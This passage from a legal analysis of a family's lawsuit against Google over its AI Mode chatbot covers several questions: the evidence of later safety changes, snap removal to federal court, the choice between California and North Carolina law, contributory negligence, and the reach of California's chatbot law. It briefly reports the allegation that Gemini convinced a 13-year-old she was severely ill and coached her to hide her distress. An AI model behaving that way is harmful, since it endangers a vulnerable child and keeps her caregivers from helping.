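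Google's main reason for tying the two together is that it can't take AI out of Search. It also says its tools are meant to support learning, not to "maximize screen time or engagement". Critics suspect a commercial motive. In *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026), one education technology critic says Google was trying to "force people to use AI". *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that students, teachers and parents protested outside a Google office in Chicago on November 11, and that some Google employees also objected.

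Dozens of members of Congress accuse Google of using its dominance in search to push schools into taking its AI. They have asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, to investigate. The FTC's head of consumer protection said the agency was taking the issue "very, very seriously" but would not say whether it had opened an investigation.

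The policy should strengthen Google's position in future cases. Once it is in force, pupils will get AI in Search only after an administrator turns it on, so Google can argue that the school agreed. The Texas parents argue that schools which depend on Google Search have no free choice. That argument has some merit, though schools can use other search engines and several are considering doing so. In December 2025, Emma's school did not get to decide whether to turn on AI Mode, because it was already available.

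### Later safety changes as evidence

The Texas parents are challenging the November policy, so their judge will hear about it. Emma's jury might not, because Google announced the policy more than seven months after her crisis, and courts usually don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove that the defendant was at fault.

Courts have two reasons for this. A company might delay fixing a danger if the repair could help someone win a lawsuit against it. A repair is also weak evidence of earlier carelessness, since people can learn from an accident that a reasonable person would not have predicted. In 1869, the English judge Baron Bramwell mocked the opposite view as the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

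Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars evidence of later safety measures as proof of negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. California's rule is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man was hurt when his vehicle plunged into a canyon, and he blamed an aluminium gearbox. The manufacturer later switched to iron. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch because the claim was for strict liability. It doubted that a mass manufacturer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a product dangerous just to keep evidence of a repair out of one trial. A California judge could therefore let jurors consider Google's policy on Emma's design-defect claim but tell them to ignore it when deciding whether Google was careless, an instruction they may find hard to follow.

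Besides the exception for disputes about feasibility, the federal rule lets a judge admit evidence of a later change to contradict a witness, or to show that the defendant controlled what caused the harm if the defendant denies having control. The control exception could be very useful to Emma if Google tells the jury that her school decided what she could open, because her lawyers could point out that Google later changed the settings for schools across the country.

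The policy is weaker evidence of feasibility because it shows only that Google can turn off Search and its AI together, not that it can separate them. The Los Angeles example is better evidence on that point, and Rule 407 may not exclude it. In *Pau v. Yosemite Park and Curry Co.* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that the rule did not cover a sign that the National Park Service put up after a fatal bicycle accident, because the Park Service was not the defendant. By the same reasoning, the rule would not cover a change made by a school district. Some federal courts also do not apply the rule to changes that a defendant was forced to make, so a switch ordered by the Texas judge might be admissible too.

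Google could prevent its own policy from being admitted as evidence under these two exceptions by conceding that it controlled AI Mode and that a separate switch was feasible. But it would then give up much of its defence that the school was responsible.

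## Removal to federal court and the choice between California and North Carolina law

The choice of court affects whether Emma's jury hears about Google's later policy. It also matters because a federal judge would normally have to follow *Winter*, the mushroom-book decision, but a California state judge would not. The choice of state law could matter even more, because North Carolina, where Emma lives, does not allow strict liability for defective products.

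### Google's likely ground for removal

Law360 reports that the case moved to federal court in California on Wednesday, November 4, two days after the family apparently filed it. No published account gives the federal case number, the judge, Google's stated ground for the move, or the date the family served Google with the complaint. By December 5, 2026, no news had appeared of a request to send the case back to state court. The EdTech Law Center doesn't mention the move on its case page.

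The most likely ground for removal is diversity of citizenship. Federal courts can hear a dispute under state law if no plaintiff is a citizen of the same state as any defendant and more than $75,000 is at stake. Emma and her parents appear to be citizens of North Carolina. Alphabet is a citizen of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Google LLC takes the citizenship of its owner, a holding company also based in California.

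A defendant can also remove a case that raises a question of federal law. Google (2026) gave that reason in March when it removed *Greene v. Google*, another Santa Clara case. But all eight of Emma's claims rest on state law, and a federal defence such as Section 230 or the First Amendment doesn't make a case removable. The speed of the removal also suggests that Google was relying on diversity. Google waited 38 days to remove *Greene*, and only diversity would have given it a good reason to hurry in Emma's case.

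### The home-state rule

Congress lets defendants move diversity cases to federal court because a local court might favour a local plaintiff over an outsider. That concern hardly applies to Google in Santa Clara. Under 28 U.S.C. 1441(b)(2), a defendant can't use diversity to remove a case if any defendant "properly joined and served" is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued.

The words "and served" discourage plaintiffs from keeping a case in state court by naming a local defendant they don't intend to pursue. But a literal reading also creates a loophole, which lawyers call "snap removal", that lets a local company remove the case before being served. Bloomberg Law describes how services that monitor court filings make this possible by alerting companies to new lawsuits.

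Google probably used this tactic if it removed Emma's case before being served. If her lawyers had already served either company, the home-state rule would have barred removal based on diversity.

### What the Ninth Circuit has decided

The leading Ninth Circuit decision involved a company that tried to remove a case too early. Lauren Casola submitted a complaint against Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, to a San Diego court through an online filing service on the day before Thanksgiving in 2022. A news service told Dexcom's lawyers the same day, and they filed a notice of removal the following Monday. The state court's clerk did not officially file the complaint until Tuesday afternoon, and Casola served Dexcom on Wednesday.

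In *Casola v. Dexcom, Inc.* (2024), Judge Consuelo Callahan held that removing a California case to federal court before the clerk accepts the complaint has no legal effect, because the case doesn't exist yet for the purposes of removal. She called this a "super snap removal." She did not decide whether a company can remove a case after the clerk files it but before the plaintiff serves the company.

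The conflicting filing dates for Emma's suit could therefore affect whether the removal was valid. If the lawyers submitted the complaint on Monday and the clerk accepted it only on Wednesday, after Google had sent its notice, the removal was void. Google could file a second notice, but the family might have served Google by then, which would trigger the home-state rule. This probably isn't what happened, since several news organisations reported the Monday filing. The clerk's stamp on the complaint should show which date is correct.

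Assuming the clerk filed the complaint first, Google has a good chance of staying in federal court. The facts were similar in the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Remand* (2025). Justin Hayes, who lived in Hawaii, sued his former employer, a California company, on a Friday. The company removed the case the next Wednesday, before the state court had given Hayes the papers he needed to serve the company. Judge Susan Illston thought this was the "most severe example" of the tactic and found Hayes's objections well reasoned. She still kept the case in federal court, because the statute's wording allowed the removal and most judges in her district had read it the same way.

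Judges in the district that includes Los Angeles generally reject snap removal, and a few in Northern California have too. A judge in the Southern District of California allowed one in *Higginbottom v. Dexcom, Inc.* (2024), and the plaintiff asked for permission to appeal immediately. According to Stephen McConnell, who writes for a blog about defending drug and device companies, a federal judge in Florida upheld another California snap removal in November 2025. Federal appeals courts in New York, Philadelphia and New Orleans have also accepted the tactic.

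No Ninth Circuit ruling on this question was publicly known by early December 2026. Appeals courts seldom decide it because they usually can't review an order that sends a case back to state court. If a judge keeps the case in federal court, the plaintiff normally has to wait until the case ends to appeal.

### The December 4 deadline

A plaintiff has 30 days from the notice of removal to object that the home-state rule barred removal. If Google filed a valid notice on November 4, the deadline was Friday, December 4. The family may have filed a motion that no news service has reported, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that they missed the deadline.

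Missing the deadline would waive the objection. In *Lively v. Wild Oats Markets* (2006), a trial judge sent a case back to state court on her own initiative eight months after removal, and the Ninth Circuit held that she had no power to do so based on the home-state rule. In *Catherine Sigley v. Dexcom, Inc* (2024), Sigley raised the rule 31 days after removal, and the Ninth Circuit ordered the trial judge to recall her case from state court.

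The family could object at any time that the federal court lacks jurisdiction, because the deadline doesn't apply to that objection. It would help only if the two sides shared a state of citizenship or the claim was worth $75,000 or less, and neither seems likely. If Google's first notice came before the clerk filed the complaint, the 30 days would run from a later, valid notice.

Until Google files an answer or asks for summary judgment, Emma's lawyers can also generally drop the federal case and sue again in state court. They would try to serve Google before it could remove the case again, though Google could respond with another snap removal. California pauses the time limit on most injury claims while the injured person is a child, so Emma has time to refile.

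### How a judge would choose the state law

State law still governs the claims after a case like this moves to federal court, under *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938). *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941) requires the federal court to choose between states' laws the way the local state courts would. A federal judge in California and a state judge in Santa Clara should therefore decide between California and North Carolina law in the same way.

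California uses a governmental-interest test, which has three steps:

1. The judge checks whether the two states' laws differ on the particular issue.
2. If they do, the judge asks whether each state has a real interest in applying its own law to these facts.
3. If both do, the judge applies the law of the state whose interest would suffer more if its law gave way.

The judge applies California law by default, and a party who wants another state's law has to ask for it and show how it differs. Google can do this issue by issue, so it could ask for North Carolina law on strict liability and rely on California law for another issue.

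Strict liability easily passes the first step, because section 99B-1.1 of North Carolina's General Statutes rules it out in product cases. At the second step, the family can say that California wants to deter companies based there from designing dangerous products. Google can say that North Carolina chose to limit what businesses pay for injuries within its borders.

*Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974) supports the family. A Mexican man died in a car crash in California, and Mexican law would have limited his family's damages to less than $2,000. The California Supreme Court refused to apply the limit because it was meant to protect Mexican defendants, and these defendants were Californians. Emma's lawyers can argue that North Carolina likewise has no need to protect a California company from a North Carolina child's claims.

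But the same court took a broader view of such laws in *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). Terry McCann breathed asbestos at an Oklahoma refinery in 1957, moved to California, and developed cancer decades later. He sued the New York company that had made a boiler at the refinery. Oklahoma law barred the claim as too old, and the court applied that law. It reasoned that Oklahoma had an interest in protecting all companies that did business there, including those from other states. The Ninth Circuit relied on *McCann* in *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), where buyers from 44 states sued over advertisements for a braking system. It held that each buyer's own state had the stronger interest, even though Honda's American headquarters were in California.

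Google's argument under *McCann* and *Mazza* is that Emma used AI Mode and was injured in North Carolina. The family can answer that Foster Wheeler did nothing relevant in California, whereas Google presumably made its main decisions about AI Mode at its headquarters there. This fairly distinguishes *McCann* but is less convincing against *Mazza*, because Honda had also made important decisions in California. Google would probably persuade a judge to apply North Carolina law to the strict-liability claims, but the result is far from certain.

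Those claims might survive because of Google's own contract. Its general terms of service have long applied California law to disputes about its services. If those terms covered Emma's use of Search, her lawyers could ask the judge to enforce them and skip the interest test. Google might answer that its agreement with the school applied instead, or that the clause doesn't cover an injury claim. The argument is worth making, because Google wrote the clause and would have to explain why it shouldn't apply.

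### What would survive under each state's law

If North Carolina law governs everything, Emma certainly loses two claims and probably loses the one under the chatbot law. The other five survive in some form:

| Claim | California law | North Carolina law |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, design | Available if AI Mode is a product | Not available |
| Strict liability, warning | Available if AI Mode is a product | Not available |
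| Negligent design | Available | Available, but the family must also meet a statutory test |
| Negligent failure to warn | Available | Available, except for obvious risks |
| General negligence | Available, though *Gilead* weakens it | Available, but may merge with the two claims above |
| Fraudulent concealment | Available, but hard to prove | Available, and also hard to prove |
| Negligent infliction of emotional distress | A form of negligence | A separate claim |
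| Companion chatbot law | Available if the law covers AI Mode and Emma | Not available |

The loss of strict liability would hurt the family most on their design claim. Under California's risk-benefit test, Google would have to justify its design. Under North Carolina law, the family would have to prove that Google acted unreasonably when it designed AI Mode. They would also have to prove either that Google unreasonably rejected a safer, practical design or that no reasonable person who knew the facts would use a product designed this way. The missing switch for schools still looks like their best example of a safer design, but they would need Google's engineering records to prove that such a switch was practical.

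The warning claim would change less under North Carolina law, which lets an injured person sue a maker that learns of a serious risk after releasing a product and doesn't take reasonable steps to warn about it. Google kept supplying AI Mode throughout Emma's crisis, so what it learned after December would count. North Carolina doesn't require warnings about commonly known risks, but the danger the family describes is much less familiar than a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

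North Carolina law may be better for the emotional-distress claim. In *Johnson v. Ruark Obstetrics* (1990), the state's Supreme Court let the parents of a stillborn child sue their doctors for distress without a physical injury. A plaintiff must show that the defendant's negligence foreseeably caused a severe condition that a professional could diagnose, such as chronic depression. Emma's medical records could provide evidence of such a condition. Her mother might benefit too, because North Carolina treats a relative's presence at the scene as a factor in whether the distress was foreseeable, not a requirement.

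The two states have similar rules on concealment. Like California, North Carolina requires a duty to disclose, which can arise when a company takes steps to hide a fact. The plaintiff must also have reasonably relied on the company's silence, so Emma's parents would face the same difficulty as in California.

### Emma's age and contributory negligence

North Carolina is one of the few states that still follow the rule of contributory negligence. Under that rule, an adult whose own carelessness helped cause the injury, even slightly, usually recovers nothing. California instead reduces the damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault.

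The rule is less strict for children. In North Carolina, a child under seven cannot be contributorily negligent. From seven up to 14, the law presumes that a child cannot be, but the defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence that the child was less careful than one of the same age, ability and experience should have been. From 14, the law presumes that a child can be contributorily negligent. Emma was at most 13 when she used AI Mode, so Google would have to rebut the presumption that she could not be.

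Google might point to the messages in which she recognised a problem and to her efforts to hide it. Those facts are poor evidence of carelessness if Gemini had already convinced her that she was severely ill and was coaching her to conceal her distress. Even if Google rebutted the presumption, the rule doesn't protect a defendant whose conduct was grossly negligent or wilful. The family would then need to prove its allegation that Google's leaders knew about the danger.

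Her parents do not have this protection. If a jury found that they carelessly failed to supervise her, North Carolina law could bar their own claim for the medical bills they paid, though their carelessness would not count against Emma. They have a good answer, since they say they did not know she could reach a chatbot on a school laptop.

North Carolina's rules could also cost Google more. Take an invented example in which jurors value Emma's losses at $200,000 in bills and $800,000 for suffering, and put 60% of the fault on Google, 30% on the school and 10% on Emma. In California, Google would owe $660,000. That is $180,000 of the bills, because only Emma's share is deducted, plus $480,000 for suffering, because Google pays only its own share of that. In North Carolina, Emma would get nothing if her 10% counted as contributory negligence. But if the presumption protected her, Google would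 owe the full $1 million and would have to seek a contribution from the school. Google might therefore want the court to divide the damages under California law.

North Carolina law is more favourable to Google on punitive damages, which it generally limits to three times the compensatory damages or $250,000, whichever is greater. California has no fixed limit, although the US Constitution restricts very large awards in both states.

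### Whether the California chatbot law protects a girl in North Carolina

Emma's lawyers can reasonably argue from the wording of SB 243 that it covers users outside California. Its definition of an operator mentions "a user in the state", which Google satisfies because Californians use AI Mode. The suicide-protocol duty refers simply to "users", and the right to sue belongs to any "person" injured by a violation, with no mention of California in either phrase.

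Google would answer that courts presume a California statute doesn't apply to events outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), instructors from Colorado and Arizona said Oracle owed them overtime for work in their home states. They argued that California's unfair-competition law applied because Oracle had decided at its California headquarters not to pay it. The California Supreme Court disagreed because adopting the policy was not itself unlawful. Google would apply that reasoning to any decision it made in California about AI Mode.

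*Diamond Multimedia Systems v. Superior Court* (1999) is a better precedent for Emma. Investors across the country accused a San Jose company of manipulating its share price, and the California Supreme Court let those from other states sue under California's securities law because the alleged manipulation took place in California.

The result may depend on which duty Google broke. Google would write a suicide-prevention protocol and publish it online mainly from its headquarters, so a failure to do so looks more like the conduct in *Diamond*. The notice about minors and the reminder to take a break should have appeared on Emma's screen in North Carolina, so those claims look more like *Sullivan*. But even the protocol duty depends on the chatbot engaging with users, and it engaged with Emma partly in North Carolina.

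Google could also raise a constitutional objection. A California law gave artists a share of the price when a Californian resold their work. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit struck down the part of that law that covered sales made entirely in other states. If Google ran the service from California, Emma's chats did not take place entirely in North Carolina, so this objection seems weaker than the one from *Sullivan*.

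A judge would probably read SB 243 as covering only users in California, because the legislature was regulating what companies offer there and gave no clear sign that it meant to protect children everywhere. The SB 243 claim could fail despite Google's terms of service, because a contract's choice of California law may also include California's limits on where its statutes apply.
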